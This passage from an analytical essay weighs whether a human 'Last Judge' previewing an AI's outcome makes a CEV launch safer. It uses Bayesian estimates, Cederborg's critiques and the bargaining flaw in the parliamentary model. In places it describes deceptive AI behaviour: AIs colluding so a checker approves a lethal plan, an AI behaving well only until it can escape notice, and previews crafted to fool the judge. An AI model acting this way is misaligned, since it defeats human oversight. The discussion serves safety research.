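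Fear of manipulation can also lead the designers to ignore a correct veto, as the sensible team does in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*. A team that believes previews can damage minds can blame any 0 it dislikes on the preview, and a judge who may send out only one digit can't argue. The designers should therefore agree beforehand that a 0 counts even if they suspect the judge has gone mad.

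## How much safety a yes provides, and what the check says about the designers' confidence

A 0 leaves the designers free to think again, but a 1 starts the AI for good. A judge is therefore worth having only if an outcome is safer once the judge has approved it. There is a simple argument that it isn't:

- If the extrapolation is trustworthy, the AI will do what humanity would want, and the judge is redundant.
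- If the extrapolation isn't trustworthy, neither is the preview that comes out of it, so the judge's approval means nothing.

### Redundant or misinformed

Even if the extrapolation works, a judge is redundant only if the designers are sure it works. People buy smoke alarms because they can't tell in advance whose house will catch fire. Yudkowsky was not sure in 2004. He admitted that it might be too hard to build an AI that extrapolates people's wishes as they intuitively mean it to, and that some of the problems he was still working on might be impossible or ill-defined.

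The second half assumes that any fault in the extrapolation also falsifies the preview, but working out what people would want is a different task from forecasting what an AI will do. Yudkowsky points out that calling a procedure an extrapolation of someone's wishes doesn't make it one. Designers could give that name to a program that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves. An AI with that program would have absurd aims, but it could still forecast its own actions accurately, and a judge who saw the forecast would cancel the launch. The preview fails along with the extrapolation only in some cases, such as when the AI lies or doesn't know what to mention.

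The designers could also get the preview from a separate system, such as Bostrom's oracle. Yudkowsky later gave a reason to doubt this remedy in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of difficulties he expects to be lethal. He imagines an AI that secretly wants paperclips checking the plans of another that secretly wants staples. The second AI could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its plans. If the checker can verify this commitment, both AIs gain when it approves a plan that kills everyone. An oracle that only makes forecasts and has no goals could not be bribed this way, but the designers would have to know that they had built one.

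He also argues that people can't tell whether an AI's plan will turn out well by inspecting it, because the AI will rely on facts they don't know. People in the thirteenth century who saw the design of an air conditioner would not have understood why cold air came out. A Last Judge is in a somewhat better position, because a preview describes the outcome rather than how the plan works. Those people could have understood that a room would get colder and decided whether they wanted that, but they could not have confirmed it from the design and would have had to trust whoever told them. The argument against the judge therefore holds for an AI that deceives, but not for an honest AI with the wrong goal.

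### The escape hatch

CEV's built-in means of correction might also seem to make a judge redundant. Yudkowsky calls it an escape hatch, and insists that it follows from the AI doing what extrapolated people want, since they may want it to stop, and isn't a separate rule he added. The AI also uses its greater intelligence to search for errors, unforeseen consequences and things that people would later regret.

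He gives two examples. Human moral judgment might depend on some hidden power of carbon atoms that silicon lacks. The AI would then find that it couldn't predict people's judgments, and the attempt would fail early, visibly and harmlessly. Or the AI might predict people successfully, and then predict that they don't want a machine without an immortal soul to predict them, in which case it would also stop.

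The hatch works in both examples because the fault shows up in something the AI already checks, either its record of predictions or the objections it predicts. It would not help in the potted plant case, because the AI would ask whether people want CEV and get an answer that depended on which way the leaves were waving. A living judge could still stop the launch, since the judge's objection doesn't pass through the extrapolation. However, the hatch stays in place after the launch, when the judge has no power left.

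### The trust rule

Yudkowsky's rule to trust nothing "until you see that it works better than you do" applies to combinations of subsystems as well as to each subsystem, because subsystems that each deserve trust may not work together. The rule also requires the designers to verify, before launch, that the AI is significantly better than they are at checking whether an AI of this kind works sensibly.

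This condition seems to bring back the argument against the judge. If the AI meets it, the AI is a better checker than the designers, and presumably better than a judge they picked for being broad-minded. If the AI doesn't meet it, the designers shouldn't launch it, whatever the judge thinks.

The second point is correct, and it means that a yes can't replace the designers' own verification. The first point is hasty, because a worse checker can still notice what a better one misses. Suppose the AI finds 99 percent of the faults in its own design and a person finds 60 percent. If they miss faults independently, 0.4 percent get past both, compared with 1 percent for the AI alone.

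Deciding what counts as seeing that the AI works is harder. Impressing the judge is not enough, since a persuasive AI could do that without working. *Legitimate Deliberation*, an online essay that proposes a variation on CEV, looks for conditions under which people could take an AI's word for something because they are right to, and not because the AI is superhumanly persuasive. It looks for them in a general standard of good reasoning, of which logical validity and consistent probabilities are special cases. If the designers had such a standard, they could apply it to the AI's reasoning and depend less on how the judge felt about the result.

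The designers could get more direct evidence by testing weaker versions of the AI to build a track record. However, MIRI warns that many problems will not appear in systems too weak to be dangerous. For example, an AI that can't fool its programmers may never try to look better than it is. A clean record would then show that the AI behaves well when it can't get away with behaving badly, and the launch is the first time it could.

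### The chance of disaster after a yes

In a 2010 online discussion of whether CEV might decide to torture people, one participant objected that a Last Judge only shifts the problem to the judge. The judge makes the plan safe if they can't be mistaken about what the AI will do and are willing to give up their own good and everyone else's to protect even one person from torture.

It is easy to overlook that the judge must also refuse the disasters they recognize. A judge who recognizes 90 percent of disasters, and refuses 90 percent of those, stops only 81 percent. Refusing would be hardest if the future were wonderful for almost everybody, since that would probably include the judge. Another comment in the discussion argues that a refusal needn't end the project, because if the judge sees that the AI will torture people, the designers can fix the bug and try again. This is true if the torture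 comes from a bug. But if most of extrapolated humanity wants to allow it, as in Yudkowsky's example of the 80 percent, the code is working correctly and the designers have no bug to fix.

Let q be the chance that a design leads to disaster, before anyone has seen the preview. Let m be the share of disasters the judge approves, and f the share of good outcomes the judge cancels. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of disaster after a yes is

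qm / (qm + (1 − q)(1 − f)).

The numerator is the chance that the outcome is a disaster and the judge approves it, and the denominator is the chance that the judge approves at all. If q is 0.2 and m and f are both 0.1, the judge's approval lowers the chance of disaster from 20 percent to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.72), or about 2.7 percent.

If m is 0.9 instead, the chance of disaster after a yes is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.72), or 20 percent, the same as before the yes. The judge approves nine outcomes in ten whether they are good or terrible, so the yes provides no information. A yes can even raise the chance of disaster. Suppose the judge approves 95 percent of disastrous outcomes, because everything in them is designed to please the judge, but cancels 30 percent of good ones out of shock. The chance of disaster after a yes is then 25 percent.

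The same formula shows how much depends on whether the preview fails along with the extrapolation. Suppose that in some disasters the preview is false and looks just like a good future, so the judge approves 90 percent of them. In the other disasters the preview is accurate, and the judge approves 10 percent.

| Share of disasters with a false preview | Missed disasters (m) | Chance of disaster after a yes |
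|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2.7% |
| A quarter | 30% | 7.7% |
| Half | 50% | 12.2% |
| Three quarters | 70% | 16.3% |
| All | 90% | 20.0% |

The argument against the judge assumes the last row is right, but nobody knows which row is. Yudkowsky's later arguments about deceptive AI suggest the right row is near the bottom of the table, though even at three quarters the judge would prevent some disasters.

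### Several tries

The designers may not stop at the first veto, since Yudkowsky would allow them three tries. With a single try, and the original 10 percent error rates, the chance of launching a disaster is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2.0 percent. The judge vetoes 26 percent of all designs. If each veto leads to a fresh and independent design, the chance of launching a disaster within three tries is

0.02 × (1 + 0.26 + 0.26²) ≈ 0.027, or 2.7 percent.

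The chance of launching a good outcome rises much more, from 72 to 96 percent, so the extra tries seem well worth having. A yes on the third try would also mean exactly as much as a yes on the first.

But a team's designs are not independent, because the same people produce them by the same methods. Arbital warns against a dozen tries for this reason, although its warning concerns definitions of CEV that fail to produce agreement. A project that needs a dozen definitions must have something extremely wrong with how it generates them.

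The same is true of a judge's vetoes, because each one is evidence about the team. Suppose seven teams in eight are sound, and only 10 percent of their designs are disasters. The eighth has misunderstood something basic, and 90 percent of its designs are disasters. The average is still 20 percent, and a yes on the first try still leaves a 2.7 percent chance of disaster. After one veto, a yes leaves a 7.3 percent chance. After two, it leaves about 20 percent, the same as before the judge checked anything. A yes on the twelfth try leaves a 50 percent chance, because almost any sound team would have passed long before.

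The judge's accuracy stays the same in this example. The designers can avoid the problem by finding out what they misunderstood, which is presumably why Yudkowsky wants them to rethink their whole strategy after a single failure. If they just produce another design, they should give less weight to the judge's yes each time.

### False security

A judge also affects what the designers are willing to submit. Suppose a team would not launch without a judge until it had reduced q to 0.02, but feels safe at 0.3 with one. If the judge's error rates are 10 percent, the chance of disaster after a yes is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.63), or 4.5 percent. That is far below the 30 percent chance the design would have had without the judge's check, but more than twice the 2 percent chance at which the team would have launched if it had no judge.

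This can happen even if the team isn't especially careless. A team that accepts a 2 percent risk, and knows exactly how accurate its judge is, can launch when q is about 0.155. The judge then lets the team launch earlier but doesn't make the launch safer. If the team believes that the judge misses only 1 percent of disasters, it can justify launching when q is 0.65. If the judge in fact misses 10 percent, the team has accepted a 17 percent risk that it thought was 2 percent.

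The remedy is to leave the judge out of the calculation until the design is finished. If the team launches only what it would have launched without a judge, with q at 0.02, the chance of disaster after a yes is about 0.2 percent. This is hard to do, particularly for a team that fears rivals and has an apparently good reason to stop checking.

A team that relies on a check can also end up without it. In *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, Cederborg considers cases where the check is badly implemented, reckless people remove it, or a sensible team disables it after repeated refusals. He adds that if the team launched only because it trusted the check, the check is directly responsible for any disaster that follows. For the team that launches at 0.3, a 10 percent chance that the check isn't working on the day, so that the AI starts regardless, would raise the chance that a launch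 is a disaster from 4.5 to 8.2 percent.

Disabling the check after a refusal is much more dangerous than losing it by accident, because judges mostly refuse bad designs. If the judge has vetoed this team's design, the chance that it leads to disaster is 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or 79 percent. Even if the team thinks there is an even chance that the check is stuck and always returns a 0, it should still put the chance of disaster at 43 percent. A team that expected a rival to do something worse might go ahead anyway, and Cederborg accepts that this could be a reasonable gamble. He thinks the team would be better off if somebody had already worked out what was wrong with its goal, because it might then try to stop the rival another way, even one with serious drawbacks and a lower chance of success.

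In Cederborg's first comparison, a seatbelt endangers only a driver who trusts it too much. His second comparison, with brakes, doesn't depend on overconfidence. By preventing a crash, brakes may let a driver reach a place where something much worse happens.

Another invented example shows how a good judge could have this effect. Suppose 30 percent of designs are good, 60 percent kill everyone and 10 percent lead to something far worse than extinction. The judge never cancels a good outcome, always notices when everyone dies, and notices half of the worst outcomes. With one try, the judge reduces the chance of the worst outcome from 10 to 5 percent. With three tries, the chance is 10.4 percent, slightly more than with no judge, because each time the judge cancels an ordinary failure, the designers can try again and may reach the worst outcome. The chance of a good outcome also rises, from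 30 to 62 percent, and many people would accept that trade. If the judge noticed none of the worst outcomes, their chance would rise to 19.6 percent, and the trade would be much less attractive.

Cederborg argues that one safety feature doesn't replace another. Just as a driver with good brakes still needs a map of the landmines, designers with a judge still need to study the goal they are giving the AI. He doesn't conclude that cars should have no brakes or that an AI should have no judge.

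### The flaw in the bargaining version

Cederborg's own discovery is an example of what such study can find. The Arbital article suggests that a "parliamentary model" could settle disagreements among extrapolated people. As he explains in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Bostrom proposed the model in a 2009 blog post for another purpose, and the Arbital article adapted it to CEV in 2016. Each person has a delegate who represents their extrapolated wishes. The delegates bargain over what the AI should do and then vote. They have to bargain as though a lottery would decide the vote, with an option that gets 1 percent of the votes having a 1 percent chance of winning. This imaginary lottery gives minorities some bargaining power. Without it, any solid majority, however narrow, could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

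Cederborg adds a small group of fanatics who sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves to suffer as much as possible. The bargaining then goes as follows:

1. If there is no deal, the fanatics' delegates will vote for the worst punishment a superintelligence can devise.
2. Because of the imaginary lottery, the heretics' delegates have to treat this as a small but real possibility.
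3. The fanatics would give up their small chance of the worst punishment in exchange for a large chance of a lesser one.
4. The heretics also prefer the lesser punishment to a small chance of the worst, so most of them agree to vote for it.

The lesser punishment may still be horrific, because it only has to be much milder than the worst thing a superintelligence can think of. Almost any horror a human could imagine would meet that condition.

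In his 2023 note, Yudkowsky restates the problem with simple figures. Suppose 1 percent of people want to create a hell for everyone but themselves, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 and nothing at all is worth 0, the lottery is worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to everyone else. They would rather have nothing than face the lottery, so the 1 percent can demand all the resources in the universe in return for not hurting anyone. If hell were a million times as bad as heaven is good, the lottery would be worth about −10,000, and the others would gain by accepting a certain punishment worth −9,000. That is Cederborg's result, a future far worse than extinction that most people's delegates have voted for.

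In the discussion of *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, one commenter doubts that this would matter in practice, arguing that true fanatics are rare and that people who call for eternal torture are confused and would stop on reflection. The commenter adds that minds designed for well-being, unlike evolved minds, might be capable of about as much happiness as suffering. If heaven is worth 1 and hell −1, the lottery would be worth 0.98, and the fanatics could extract at most 2 percent of the value of the future.

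These are good reasons to expect less harm, but the flaw would remain. Cederborg replies that this method gives the most extra influence to whoever is most determined to hurt others, whatever group the AI extrapolates. He also describes a milder case, in which Steve wants everyone else punished but would settle for a larger share of the distant galaxies, and he gets more of them the more hateful he is.

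Apparently nobody noticed the problem for about seven years. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Cederborg writes that it took more than a decade, which is right only if he is counting from Bostrom's blog post. Yudkowsky's harsh conclusion about designers, which may apply to him too, is that anyone who can't reliably see this problem "and scream about it" is not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

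A Last Judge might well have done better than the designers. The flaw is subtle, but a judge given an honest preview could see its worst consequences, such as billions of people in torment, without understanding imaginary lotteries. The best argument for a judge is probably that an outcome can be much easier to evaluate than the mechanism that produces it.

But the judge would probably have approved the milder case. The preview would show a prosperous future in which Steve owned a surprising number of galaxies. Even if the judge noticed, this would not make the whole future too horrible to allow, and the judge would have no way of knowing that Steve had got the galaxies by being hateful. Finding the flaw on paper also took less effort than finding it in a preview would have, and it was more informative, because a judge who caught it would have given the team a 0 with no explanation. Cederborg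 thinks almost nobody who might choose an AI's goal would now choose this version. He also expects that a team careful enough to build a working CEV would listen if someone explained such a problem.

### Prudence or an admission

Designers who appoint a judge may simply be prudent. In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky complains about people who treat fallibility as a lesson in humility, solemnly admitting that they might be wrong and then doing what they had planned anyway. He says people who understand caution devise safeguards and recovery plans instead. On this view, a Last Judge is a normal precaution, like load-testing a bridge, and needn't mean that the designers lack confidence in their design.

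The wish for a judge could also be an admission that the design isn't ready. When Rovner raised a worry about coerced minorities, Yudkowsky answered by pointing to the Last Judge. He was using the judge to make up for a weakness that both men could see, rather than as a backup for a design he believed to be sound.

One way to tell the difference is to ask what the designers would do if the judge fell ill and had no replacement. The team that reduced q to 0.02 would regret losing the judge but could still defend launching. The team at 0.3 could not defend a launch without the judge, which means it was relying on one person's reaction to a preview to make up for an unfinished design.

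This test is a little unfair to CEV, because nobody can see a CEV work before it runs. Even excellent designers would have some doubt that only seeing the outcome could reduce. They can reasonably want a judge because of that doubt, provided they have already dealt with every problem they know of.

Yudkowsky later went further than admitting that CEV needs a check. On Arbital he recommends it only to people who are extremely confident that they can give an AI a complicated goal, and he lists reasons why a first project should not try. CEV is an open-ended mission that the AI carries out on its own, which is harder to make safe than a limited task, and the goal is strange and refers back to itself. Even phrases like "know more" depend on human values, so the designers might first have to build an AI that learns what they mean by their instructions, then tell it to carry out CEV. He thinks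 CEV would be a sensible first goal only if it turned out to be simpler than it looks and the designers had an unusually long time to prepare.

He is blunter in *AGI Ruin*. An AI that runs CEV and accepts no correction has to want exactly what humanity would want, and he considers this "far out of reach for our first try". He also expects the alternative, an AI that doesn't share our values but lets people correct it, to fail, though he considers it less hopeless. By then he would accept a powerful AI that carried out one crucial task with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, and he writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". By that standard, whether a good future would shock the judge is a much less pressing concern.

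Yudkowsky doesn't think the alignment problem is impossible in principle. He thinks most of the danger comes from having to succeed on the first try that could kill everyone. With unlimited retries, people might work out in a hundred years which ideas are sound. A reliable preview would provide some of those retries, because the designers could see a fatal mistake before it took effect. But Yudkowsky now denies that people can check the output of an AI powerful enough to save the world and then safely use it. If he is right, a Last Judge would give a first project very little protection, and the project would be foolish to take risks because it had one.

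He hasn't given up CEV as an ideal. On Arbital, its role is to settle what people can agree in advance to do next, after a first AI with a limited task has removed the immediate danger. A judge would be much more useful at that stage, because a veto would no longer leave the world to careless rivals. In the earlier example, a squeamish judge reduced the chance of a good future from 50 to 47 percent, because a veto left only a 20 percent chance of one. If the first AI had made the world safe enough that a veto left a 95 percent chance, the same judge would raise the overall chance to 92 percent.
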